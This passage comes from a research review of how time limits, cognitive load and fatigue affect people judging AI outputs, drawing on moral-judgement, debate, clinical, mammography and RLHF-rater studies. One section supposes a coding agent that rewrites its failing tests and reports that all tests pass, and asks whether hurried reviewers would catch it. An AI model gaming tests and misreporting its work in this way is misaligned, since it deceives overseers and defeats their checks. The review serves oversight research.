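| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Lifeboat, reworded | – | – | 23% | 18% |
| All dilemmas | 48.6% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

Neither overall difference was significant. The time-pressure experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect, so a 35-second limit is unlikely to have a large general effect. The load experiment was less sensitive. In the time-pressure total, shifts in different directions on individual dilemmas partly cancel out. Time pressure made people significantly more willing to push the stranger off the footbridge, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts, and, after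 adjustment for age, gender and country, less willing to throw someone out of the lifeboat.

Later studies mostly agree with the overall result. Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, asked 1,500 people about transactions that many find repugnant, such as selling kidneys. People chose the more repugnant but more efficient option 33% of the time under a time limit and 31% of the time after a delay, which was not a significant difference. Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues (2024), in *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, let students read a story at their own pace, then gave them 8 seconds to read a proposed action and decide. Choices were almost identical with and without the limit, but the study had only 53 students, too few to detect a modest effect.

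Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 effects from experiments with a total of 14,003 participants. The combined effect was in the direction Greene's theory predicts but was not statistically significant. Some researchers still consider the matter open. For example, *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* cites several experiments in which a memory task made people less willing to sacrifice one person for others.

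A 35-second limit may also not have hurried people much. In Persson and Tinghög's study, people with that limit took 21 seconds on average and missed the deadline on only about 1% of the questions. Tinghög and colleagues checked that time pressure made people more intuitive, using a puzzle about drawing a winning jellybean from one of two bowls, but the puzzle had a 7-second limit. Persson and Tinghög did find an effect with a 7-second limit on choices about money. When people could choose either 10 each or 10 for themselves and 18 for a stranger, 64% of those who were hurried chose equal shares, compared with 56% of the others. These choices differ from the kidney question in more than their time limit, so this does not prove that a tighter limit would have changed the moral verdicts.

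### Whether the findings conflict

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A trolley dilemma specifies the action to judge and rules out everything else, usually with the words "the only way". Participants don't have to think of alternatives, so failing to think of some would hardly affect their answers. Josh's story, by contrast, leaves open what he can do, which is what the experimenters asked about.

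The cake study provides the best evidence that the two kinds of experiment measure different things, because it asked both kinds of question about the same immoral actions. People in a hurry were more likely to call these actions impossible, but hurry had no detectable effect on whether people found them permissible. The lack of effect on permissibility could be partly because most people reject lying about nuts however long they have to decide, which would leave little room for hurry to make them stricter.

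The results for improbable actions suggest that hurry can change a moral verdict when the verdict depends on whether the action is a real option. The time limits also differ, and people may recover the missing possibilities well before 35 seconds are up. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that asked about both possibility and permissibility at several time limits.

Cognitive load can change how people reach a verdict without changing the verdict, as Greene's own experiment suggests. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes how participants read a dilemma while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key whenever a 5 appeared. Tinghög and colleagues report that the 82 participants gave the same verdicts with and without the digits, but took 0.75 seconds longer to endorse a sacrifice under load. Similarly, if reviewers approve 90% of an AI system's outputs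 whether they have two minutes or ten, an auditor shouldn't conclude that they consider the same possible faults in both cases. The rates may match because few of the outputs contain a fault that only the slower reviewers would have looked for.

### Would a hurried judge overlook deception?

Suppose a coding agent reports that its program passes every test. The ordinary explanation is that the program works. An unusual one is that the tests ran on an old copy of the file, and a dishonest one is that the agent rewrote the tests it was failing. The hypothesis is that a reviewer short of time will tend not to consider the unusual and dishonest explanations. It remains a hypothesis because the experiments on default possibilities were about people, such as Josh and Emily, rather than AI agents.

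HyGene and the default-set account both give reason to expect that reviewers under pressure will fail to consider unusual errors. However, when Phillips's group compared fast and slow judgements, they reported that people answering quickly were less likely to judge immoral and irrational actions possible. For improbable actions, the drop they reported was in judgements of permissibility. The evidence on immoral actions is firmer, since it has held up in the group's own follow-up and in Watkins and Brandt's replication. It also supports a prediction HyGene does not make, that a reviewer could miss that an agent has rewritten the tests even if agents do this quite often.

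The participants were shown the alternative and called it impossible, whereas the reviewer has to think of it. Plausibly, people seldom think of things they would hastily dismiss, and Phillips interprets the results that way, but the experiments measured only the dismissal.

Another is that the agent is a machine. If the default exists to help people choose their own actions, they have less reason to rely on it when working out what someone else has done, though they still relied on it with Josh and Emily. Reviewers might not have the same moral expectations of a coding agent, or might expect it to cheat if they have read about AI systems cheating on tests. A reviewer whose job is to find faults may also start from a different set of possibilities. The war study is weak evidence that a new setting does not easily change the default, since reviewing code has little in common with a battlefield.

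The experiments asked about possibility and permission, whereas reviewers usually judge quality. Still, Phillips and Cushman's third study suggests that the default can influence judgements that never mention possibility. The agreement among the five moral questions suggests that, if a rating form asks separately whether an answer is accurate, honest and helpful, hurried raters might give one overall impression three times. A high honesty score would then mean little more than that the answer looked good. A company that records time on task could check whether the three scores agree more closely when raters work fast. It should compare each rater's fast ratings with the same rater's slow ones, because careless raters may both hurry and repeat their scores.

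The difference in time is the hardest to assess. Two minutes is 80 times as long as 1.5 seconds, but raters spend most of it reading. The rater in the savings example would need more than three minutes to read both answers, so they could have a few seconds or none left to go beyond a default and consider what might be wrong. How much a rater reflects depends more on the time left after reading than on the official limit.

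Doctors' work is a closer parallel, because a diagnosis takes longer than a second or two and requires the doctor to think of alternatives. The results are mixed:

- *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 42 physicians worked through written cases. Those whom the researchers made to feel behind schedule were faster and less accurate. Two other studies did not find the same.
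- In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, 32 of 39 emergency physicians listed the expected diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung, for one case. Time pressure made them faster but had no significant effect on whether they listed it (p = 0.09). The way the researchers framed the case did have an effect.
- *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* comes closest to measuring a comparison set. Junior doctors mentioned an average of 3.18 possible diagnoses in the 11 cases where they felt short of time, and 3.25 in the other 44. The doctors reported the pressure themselves, and 11 cases are too few to rule out a meaningful difference.
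- In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions with the help of a search tool. They got 65% right under low time pressure and 41% under high. The participants chose among answers supplied to them, so the loss probably came from finding less information and not from considering fewer answers.

One medical student interviewed for *Fourth-year medical students' experiences of diagnostic consultations* thought his patient was having panic attacks, felt he had no time to think of anything else, and "just ploughed on with my one differential" (a differential is a candidate diagnosis). His account shows that someone can fail to consider alternatives in a consultation lasting minutes, but not how often this happens. Because a disease can't be dishonest, even a large and careful study of diagnosis would not show whether hurried judges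 overlook deception.

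## Setting the time allowed for each judgement

The rater in the savings example had two minutes for a task that takes more than three minutes to read. Whoever set that limit could have spotted the problem by timing a few people as they did the task without a clock. A sensible procedure has five steps:

1. Run a pilot in which judges take as long as they like.
2. Look at the spread of the times as well as the average.
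3. Set the limit high enough for the slower judgements.
4. When the real work starts, check which judges and which items reach the limit.
5. Try more than one limit, and compare accuracy separately on correct and incorrect outputs.

The procedure is an inference from several experiments, none of which tested all of it.

### From a pilot to a limit

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) set their time limit in much this way in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Their judges chose between two answers to a question about a long story. Hired writers had argued for each answer, quoting short passages from the story as evidence, and other writers had then attacked those arguments. The study was an early test of debate, with people standing in for the AI debaters.

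In the pilot, 32 freelancers judged each question three times. They began with the first round of quotations, with or without the arguments, then saw the second round, and finally got access to the story. Only the last judgement had a time limit, which was five minutes. The researchers kept the 16 judges who did best and looked at how long those judges had taken.

| Judgement | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
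|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 49 s | 73 s | 101 s |
| After the second round | 35 s | 56 s | 82 s |
| With the story | 54 s | 117 s | 195 s |

In the main experiment, judges would have the arguments and the story at the same time, so the researchers added the third quartiles for the first round and the story, the times within which three quarters of the judgements were made. The total was 296 seconds, and they set the limit at five minutes. Using the medians would have given a limit of 190 seconds, too short for many of the slower judgements.

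Adding quartiles is a rough method. A judge who is slow with the arguments may be quick with the story, so the sum probably covers more than three quarters of cases. Timing the whole task would give a more reliable figure. The five-minute cap in the pilot is a smaller problem, because it can't change the third quartile unless at least a quarter of the judgements reach it, though the cap may still have hurried some judges.

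For routine rating, a time limit set at the third quartile of completion times for the whole task is probably too short. It would cut off a quarter of judgements, and these would tend to be on long or difficult outputs. A limit near the 95th percentile, with a way to ask for more time, seems safer. If the outputs vary a lot in length, a single limit also gives short ones too much time or long ones too little. One remedy is to allow time for reading each output at an ordinary pace, plus a fixed period for checking that can be estimated from the pilot.

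The limit also depends on whose times go into the calculation. The five-minute limit was based on the times of the 16 judges who then worked under it. A company that times its best raters and applies the resulting limit to everyone will rush the others.

Some researchers use pilot studies to choose time limits that put people under pressure. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. The experts had 10 seconds per image, the average time of the fastest person in the pilot. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, found that people took an average of 20 minutes to complete a writing task without a limit. The researchers then allowed 10 minutes to make people feel rushed and 30 minutes to avoid rushing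 them. Limits like the 10 seconds and 10 minutes are useful for stress tests, but they should not be used in everyday work.

### When judges finish early

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had earlier given 194 online workers 90 seconds for the same kind of question. Most of the stories were science fiction of about 5,000 words. Workers could read the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting the timer. When the timer ran out, the material disappeared and they had 30 more seconds to choose.

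Workers saw each question in one of three versions. The first showed only the story, the second added quotations that the writers had selected, and the third added an argument of up to 500 characters for each answer. Workers alternated between the versions over three rounds but never judged the same question twice, and three workers judged each question. The researchers give exact accuracy figures for three groups of questions, having picked the wrong answer differently in each group. The table shows the range across those groups.

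| Material | Correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 62.5–70.2% | 69 s |
| Story and quotations | 72.3–74.0% | 54 s |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% | 57 s |

The quotations made people faster and more accurate. The arguments did not improve on the quotations. Workers who spent longer on the task, on average, were no more accurate than the others.

While the writers were still producing arguments, Parrish and colleagues tested different time limits with a smaller group of judges. The limit was 60 seconds at first, but several judges said they couldn't finish reading the arguments. The researchers raised it to 90 seconds for half of the second round, then split the third round between 90 and 120. Accuracy hardly changed, and was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. Longer limits helped most when judges had only the story, so the researchers concluded that a lack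 of reading time was probably not why the arguments didn't help.

These results do not show that time is unimportant, because every limit in the pilot forced people to skim or search, and nobody judged without a limit. Reading the 5,000-word story at 240 words a minute takes about 21 minutes, so a judge could read about 5% of it in 60 seconds and 10% in 120 seconds. Accuracy might have risen a good deal at ten minutes.

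Most workers in the main study also finished before time ran out. Someone who submits an answer after 57 seconds gains nothing when the limit goes from 90 seconds to 120. The lack of a link between time spent and accuracy is weak evidence too, because it comes from comparing different people. Slow workers may have been careful, or they may have been weaker readers who needed the time to do as well as everyone else.

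Pay may explain some of the early finishing. Workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer. The researchers kept the base pay low to discourage guessing, and the bonus rewarded accuracy on each question, but workers could still earn more per hour by answering quickly, provided there were enough questions to go round. The researchers estimated that someone who took 90 seconds per question and got 65% right would make $16.40 an hour. At 60 seconds, the same accuracy would have paid $24.60, more than the $22 a worker would have made by taking the full 90 seconds and getting every question right.

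In the untimed pilot of the two-turn study, the better judges took a median of 73 seconds over the first round of material, before they had seen the story. Workers with a 90-second limit took 57 seconds over the arguments, quotations and story together. The comparison only suggests that people take longer without a time limit, because the two groups also differed in recruitment and screening.

The five-minute limit did not make the arguments useful either. Judges in the main two-turn experiment could abstain, and Parrish and colleagues set the bonuses so that it paid to do so below 60% confidence in some rounds and below 75% in others. These are the results after both rounds of argument:

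| Material and abstention threshold | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations, 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Quotations and arguments, 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Quotations, 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Quotations and arguments, 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

With abstentions excluded, neither the arguments nor the threshold had a significant effect on accuracy. The arguments had not helped judges at 90 seconds, and they still did not help when judges had more than three times as long and could read replies to them. The tight limit is therefore unlikely to fully explain the first result. Some later debate experiments, run under different conditions, had better results.

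### Correct and incorrect outputs

A time limit can do serious harm without affecting overall accuracy. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are sound and 100 are flawed.

| | Longer limit | Shorter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs approved | 828 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Flawed outputs approved | 40 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Correct verdicts | 88.8% | 89.0% |

Reviewers approve 25 more flawed outputs under the shorter limit. It still looks marginally better because hurried reviewers approve more outputs, both sound and flawed, and most outputs are sound, so most of the extra approvals are correct.

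Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues found a similar result in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). In their larger experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens using sets of logical rules. An AI adviser recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that suggested 60 seconds per alien but didn't enforce it.

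Among people who saw the AI's recommendation from the start, those with timers took 41 seconds per alien and those without took 76. The best medicine earned 1 point and the second-best half a point, and the average score was 0.74 with timers and 0.77 without. But people with timers agreed with wrong or second-best recommendations 59% of the time, compared with 41% for the others. A manager who saw only speed and scores would have considered the timers very successful. People without AI advice scored 0.51 with timers and 0.66 without, so the advice masked much of the effect of time pressure on people's own reasoning.

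*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect AI advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct AI advice. To count these mistakes, an auditor needs some outputs whose correctness is already known. One way to get them is to plant errors in the outputs.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the time that 47 people had to predict whether students would pass a course. The participants practised on 15 cases and then judged 36 more with an AI's prediction in view. In eight of the 36, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, depending on the block, and couldn't move on early.

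People rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The true gain from the extra 15 seconds could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points. On the other 28 cases, about seven of which the AI also got wrong, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time whatever the time limit. Extra time seems to have helped people catch errors they knew enough to recognise, without making them more suspicious in general.

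Auditors should be careful when using planted errors to set the time limit. Rastogi and colleagues chose cases in which people knew enough to see that the AI was wrong. The errors an AI system makes by itself may be harder to spot, so a limit that is long enough for planted errors could be too short for these.

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, aiming to allow more time where it would help most. The table below covers cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong.

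| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| About 18 seconds for every case | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds, at random | 36.2% |
| 25 seconds because the AI was unsure | 37.5% |
| The same, and people knew the AI was unsure | 43.8% |
| 25 seconds, no AI prediction | 61.8% |

The extra time helped little until the researchers also told people whether the AI's confidence was low or high. Everyone who received that information also had the matching schedule, so the information alone may explain the improvement. The last row is more troubling because people who never saw the AI's wrong answer did far better than people who saw it and had just as long to think.

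Experts also rely more on AI advice when they have less time. The 28 participants in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment first estimated the tumour cells unaided, then repeated the estimates at least two weeks later with an AI's figure in view. Both times, they had the ten-second timer for half the images. *Reliance* here measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that reliance rose from 0.48 without the timer to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Its test also involved 28 participants in computational pathology and may use the same data as Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, so it is safer to count the two papers as one piece of evidence.

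Under time pressure, the experts relied on the AI more, but whether it agreed with their earlier estimate appeared to matter less. Rosbach and colleagues had expected the opposite, that time pressure would make the experts favour advice that matched their own mistakes. Hurried experts may have stopped comparing the AI's figure with their own judgement, although the experiment didn't measure this.

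Errors that judges make under time pressure can spread when their verdicts become training data. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a language model on the approval of time-limited human judges can raise approval of its answers without making them more correct.

Comparing time limits takes some care, because people can keep hurrying after a limit is removed. In Swaroop and colleagues' other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After one timed block, they kept working much as if the timers were still there, so the researchers had to give each person a single condition in the larger experiment. A company that tests two limits should likewise assign them to different raters, and it should not run an "untimed" pilot with people who have just spent a week under a tight limit.

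### When the judge first sees the AI's answer

How much a judge benefits from a given amount of time can depend on what they do before the AI's answer appears. Zhi and colleagues tested this with 393 people who played city councillors. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay explaining whether to accept a settlement from a company that had polluted the local water. A chatbot with access to the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of how trustworthy the sources were, and lost points for errors.

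| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

In the 10-minute groups, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes the order was reversed, but the differences between the four groups were no longer significant. There is stronger evidence that the benefit of extra time depended on when people had the chatbot (p < 0.001). Those who started alone gained three or four points from 20 more minutes, while those who started with the chatbot gained about one.

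Zhi and colleagues also counted the valid arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not mentioned to the writer. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people who never had the chatbot produced 2.10 more of these arguments, and people who got it late produced 1.80 more. The increase was only 0.28 for people who had it early and 0.07 for those who had it throughout. The extra time added alternatives mainly for people who began by thinking for themselves, which looks like narrowing, although part of the difference comes from how the arguments were counted. People who had the chatbot throughout saw nearly twice as many valid arguments from it in 30 minutes as in 10, and the count left out any argument it had shown them.

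People with 30 minutes also benefited from late access because their essays were less one-sided than those of people who never had the chatbot, though they contained about as many arguments. Eight of the 48 people in the late-access group had argued only against the settlement until the chatbot became available, and then added arguments for the settlement that the chatbot had also given.

Raters usually see the AI's output immediately, so they are most like the people who had the chatbot from the start. If the result carries over from writing essays to judging answers, a longer limit will help raters less than expected unless they get some of the time before they see the output. The savings rater could work out the doubling time first, which takes under a minute with a calculator, and then read the two answers. Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment offers some support. Under the timers,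 people who had to choose a medicine before seeing the AI's recommendation agreed with bad advice 44% of the time, compared with 59% for people who saw the recommendation immediately. Those who chose first also took 14 seconds longer per alien.

Asking people for an initial answer before they see the AI's suggestion changes the effect of time pressure. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time people had to study a problem before answering and the time they had to reconsider their answer in light of the AI's suggestion. The effect of study time depended on the task. People followed the AI more often when they had more time to reconsider.

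This seems to contradict the other experiments, and it is an exception to what *Offloading Score* (2026) calls robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. The likely explanation is that hurried people keep the answer they already have, whether the AI gave it first or they had committed to one of their own. Cao and colleagues did find that people tended to stick to their initial responses.

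A short second period is therefore not a reliable way to reduce over-reliance. It might stop people from adopting the AI's mistakes, but it could equally stop them from correcting their own. If a task has two phases, each should be timed separately in the pilot and have its own limit.

### Signs that a limit is wrong

The clearest sign that a limit is too short is that judges catch more flawed outputs when other judges, working on the same items, have longer. Overall accuracy may not reveal this, for the reasons above. Other signs are cheaper to collect:

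- Verdicts bunch up in the last few seconds, or items time out with no verdict at all.
- Judges approve a larger share of long outputs than of short ones, although a check of known cases finds just as many flaws in the long ones.
- Judges skip or pass on the long items.
- Judges report that they can't finish reading, as several did in Parrish and colleagues' pilot at 60 seconds.

Any of these could have another cause. For example, long outputs may be harder to judge, in which case more time would help only up to a point. A trial with a longer limit on a few hundred items would help show whether the time limit is the cause.

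A limit is needlessly long if almost everyone finishes well before it and judges with a shorter limit catch just as many flaws. Early finishing isn't enough by itself, as the pay rates in the 90-second study suggest. Unused time matters little when judges can submit as soon as they are ready, but it lengthens the shift when they have to wait. A company can check whether judges are using the time by recording when each one last changed an answer or scrolled through the text. A judge who settles on a verdict after 20 seconds and does nothing for the next 100 is probably waiting.

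Raising the time limit won't help judges who finish early and still miss many flaws. They may miss flaws because they are paid per item, have a quota to meet, or lack expertise or interest, and the remedy depends on the cause. Some researchers set a minimum time as well as a maximum. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing before they could decide whether to follow the AI's advice. A minimum prevents the fastest verdicts, but judges can still spend that time looking at something else.

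## Planning sessions and queues against fatigue and divided attention

Fatigue may affect judgements even when the time limit is generous. People who watch for rare events often miss more of them as time goes on, but experts who read medical scans at their own pace seem not to. Rating AI outputs resembles both jobs in some ways.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss more aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. According to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, it can begin within five minutes on some tasks.

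*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of attempts to explain why observers detect fewer targets as a task goes on. For someone reviewing AI outputs, the targets are the flawed ones. Tired observers may become worse at telling targets from everything else (lower *sensitivity*), want stronger evidence before they report a target (a stricter *criterion*), or stop paying attention for a while (*lapses*).

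Suppose a fresh reviewer flags 80% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. Later in the shift, the same reviewer flags only 65% of the flawed ones. The share of sound outputs they flag gives a clue to the reason. (The figures are invented, and the middle rows use the standard signal detection model.)

| Reviewer | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80% | 10% |
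| Lower sensitivity | 65% | 20% |
| Stricter criterion | 65% | 4% |
| Lapses, with unread outputs approved | 65% | 8% |

Narrowing would probably resemble the last two rows, because a reviewer who considers fewer possible flaws should flag fewer outputs of both kinds. Auditors who find this pattern can't tell which of the three caused it.

Researchers still disagree about whether the vigilance decrement reflects lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion for responding. In many experiments people raised so few false alarms that the number could hardly fall, which can make a stricter criterion look like lower sensitivity. One team asked people to spot the names of four-legged creatures and included the names of other creatures as tempting wrong answers. When the team compared responses to the two kinds of name, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter criterion remained.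 Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but think it would be wrong to rule out lost sensitivity in every task. An auditor who wants to know why reviewers miss flaws should therefore plant some sound outputs that look suspicious, as well as flawed ones.

Expectations may also contribute. Observers tend at first to overestimate how common targets are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. A reviewer who learns that 99% of the outputs in a queue are sound could become less inclined to flag any, even without being tired.

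### Experts who set their own pace

The largest study of real work, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, each read by two of 360 experts. The experts chose their own speed and took breaks when they liked. The share of cancers they detected did not change measurably over 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more.

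Their false alarms fell as the session went on. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start, 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. They also sped up, from 74 seconds per case to 55. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would amount to 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a similar drop in false alarms, but also a 5% fall in cancers detected over the first 100 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became more reluctant to recall women, and that this reduced cancer detection more in Norway because of the readers' initial threshold for recall there. They also suggest that readers stop searching each image sooner as a session goes on. In HyGene, a search for alternatives can similarly end early.

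Experts may manage with a shorter search because they can tell within a fraction of a second that a scan looks abnormal. A flaw in a long proof or a wrong assumption in a savings calculation can't be spotted that quickly. The experts could also stop when they felt tired, so they may have worked long sessions only when they felt fit to. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked that the fall in recalls was not simply due to differences between people who work long and short sessions, but their check doesn't show what would happen if someone else set the session length. The result is weak support for making raters work through a fixed queue.

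### Hundreds of millions of labels

The large dataset closest to AI rating comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) studied the people who score web pages for Bing. Microsoft had trained and tested these judges, audited their work and paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. The scores ran from 0 to 100.

| Factor | Difference in score |
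|---|---|
| Hour of the day | From 3.8 below average to 2.7 above |
| Day of the week | From 1.0 below average to 1.2 above |
| Each further hour in a session | 1.1 higher |
| Each earlier page seen from the same site | 0.5 higher |
| Individual judges (middle half) | 13 apart |

The effect of session length is small compared with the differences between judges, but it could still matter because Bing uses the scores to compare versions of its search engine, which usually differ by a few points at most. Judges gave their lowest scores between 2 and 6 in the morning and higher ones in the early afternoon, and adjusting for differences between judges did not remove this effect. If a company had its old AI model rated overnight and its new one at lunchtime, the new one could look better for that reason alone.

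In one case, a score that normally varied by about 0.1 points a day fell by nearly 1.5 almost overnight. The drop came mainly from judges in a few countries and disappeared when Microsoft collected new labels. A major religious festival had just begun in most of those countries, so the judges may have been tired or hungry, though nobody could confirm this.

As a session went on, judges worked faster and gave higher, less varied scores. Thomas and colleagues think tired judges find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it. But their session analysis did not compare the scores with known answers, and the mammogram readers also became faster and less suspicious without missing more cancers. Speeding up is a reason to check accuracy, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

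The first label in a session influences later ones, an effect called *anchoring*. Judges whose first label was "bad" were 9% more likely than average to use "bad" again later in the session, and those who began with "perfect" were 47% more likely to use "perfect" again. The second label was the most likely to match the first, and the effect disappeared some time after the tenth.

### Rulings before and after meals

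The best-known evidence on tired decision-makers comes from parole hearings in Israel. Shai Danziger and two colleagues reported in 2011 that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a meal break. The researchers suggested that judges who were tired, hungry or mentally depleted took the easy option of leaving prisoners where they were.

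Critics have offered more mundane explanations. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), Andreas Glöckner argues that the size of the effect is overestimated. According to Kancelaria Skarbiec's *The Myth of the Hungry Judge*, he reasons that favourable rulings take longer, so a sensible judge avoids starting one just before a break, and his simulations show that this could produce the pattern. Two other critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session. In Nautilus' *impossibly hungry judges*, a psychologist argues that such a large drop is so unlikely that psychologists should neither teach nor cite the finding. Fatigue may still have some effect, but the original figures are a poor guide to its size.

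*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. It covers 231,076 calls to 174 Swedish nurses on a medical advice line, and the researchers fixed their analysis before they had the data. For part of the afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just arrived, and calls went to them almost at random. The first group had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and the second for 0.6.

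If fatigue mattered, the first group should have chosen their usual urgency rating more often and rated calls as more urgent. They did neither, and nurses showed neither pattern before a break compared with after it. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was the predicted one. An earlier study led by Emil Persson, one of the researchers, found that surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and 20% of the last.

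Andersson and colleagues did not measure whether the ratings were correct, and the nurses handled about 21 calls in a typical shift, far fewer items than many raters get through. Results differ in other fields. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which became less accurate as financial analysts issued more in a day.

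The Swedish method is worth copying even for companies that expect a different result. Different patients call at different hours, and the researchers found a time-of-day pattern in their pilot data that they could have mistaken for fatigue. A company can avoid this mistake by staggering shifts and giving the same items at the same hour to raters who have just started and raters who are about to finish.

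### When tired raters do more than add noise

Suppose fresh raters prefer the correct one of two answers 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' reward scores is the log-odds of that rate, ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. Now suppose the last third of the labels come from tired raters.

| Tired raters | Their preference for the correct answer | Pooled preference | Log-odds |
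|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as well as fresh ones | 70% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Choose at random | 50% | 63% | 0.55 |
| Lean towards the wrong answer | 45% | 62% | 0.48 |

More labels of the same kind would not restore the 70%. At these sizes, a shared tilt does only slightly more damage than random choices. But random choices can only pull the pooled preference towards 50%, so the correct answer keeps some advantage, while a larger shared tilt can reverse the preference.

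In this example, if a third of the labels come from tired raters, the pooled preference falls below 50% only when those raters choose the correct answer less than 10% of the time. If two thirds of the labels come from tired raters, the threshold is 40%. Reversal is also easier when the flaw is subtle. If fresh raters choose the correct answer only 55% of the time and tired raters supply a third of the labels, the preference reverses once tired raters choose correctly less than 40% of the time.

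Training can magnify the change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that, under an idealised form of RLHF, a change of Δr in the reward gap multiplies the relative odds of the two answers by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With λ at 0.5, the random labels would multiply the trained model's odds of giving the correct answer rather than the wrong one by 0.55, and the tilted labels would multiply them by 0.48, compared with using fresh raters throughout.

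As with cognitive load, if fatigue made overseers more lenient towards all answers, their pairwise preferences would not change. Preferences would shift only if tired overseers favoured one kind of answer, such as the more fluent one. That is plausible, but the Bing data on sessions don't show it.

Shared conditions can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research, in which a correlation of ρ between the labels of raters in the same group of n multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters give about as much information as 48 independent ones. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

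High agreement between raters therefore doesn't prove that their labels are sound. Testing the reward model on labels held back from the same dataset won't reveal the problem, because tired raters produced some of those too. To detect it, a company would need a separate test set labeled by rested raters who had enough time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for drift within sessions and for raters whose preferences shift at the same time. They would adjust for the topic, the AI model and changes to the guidelines. If no drift remained, their hypothesis would be weaker. They also predict that raters exposed to disturbing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. They report no measured effects.

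### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues have data on inconsistent raters from two public datasets. In one, PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing in different words, the scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another.

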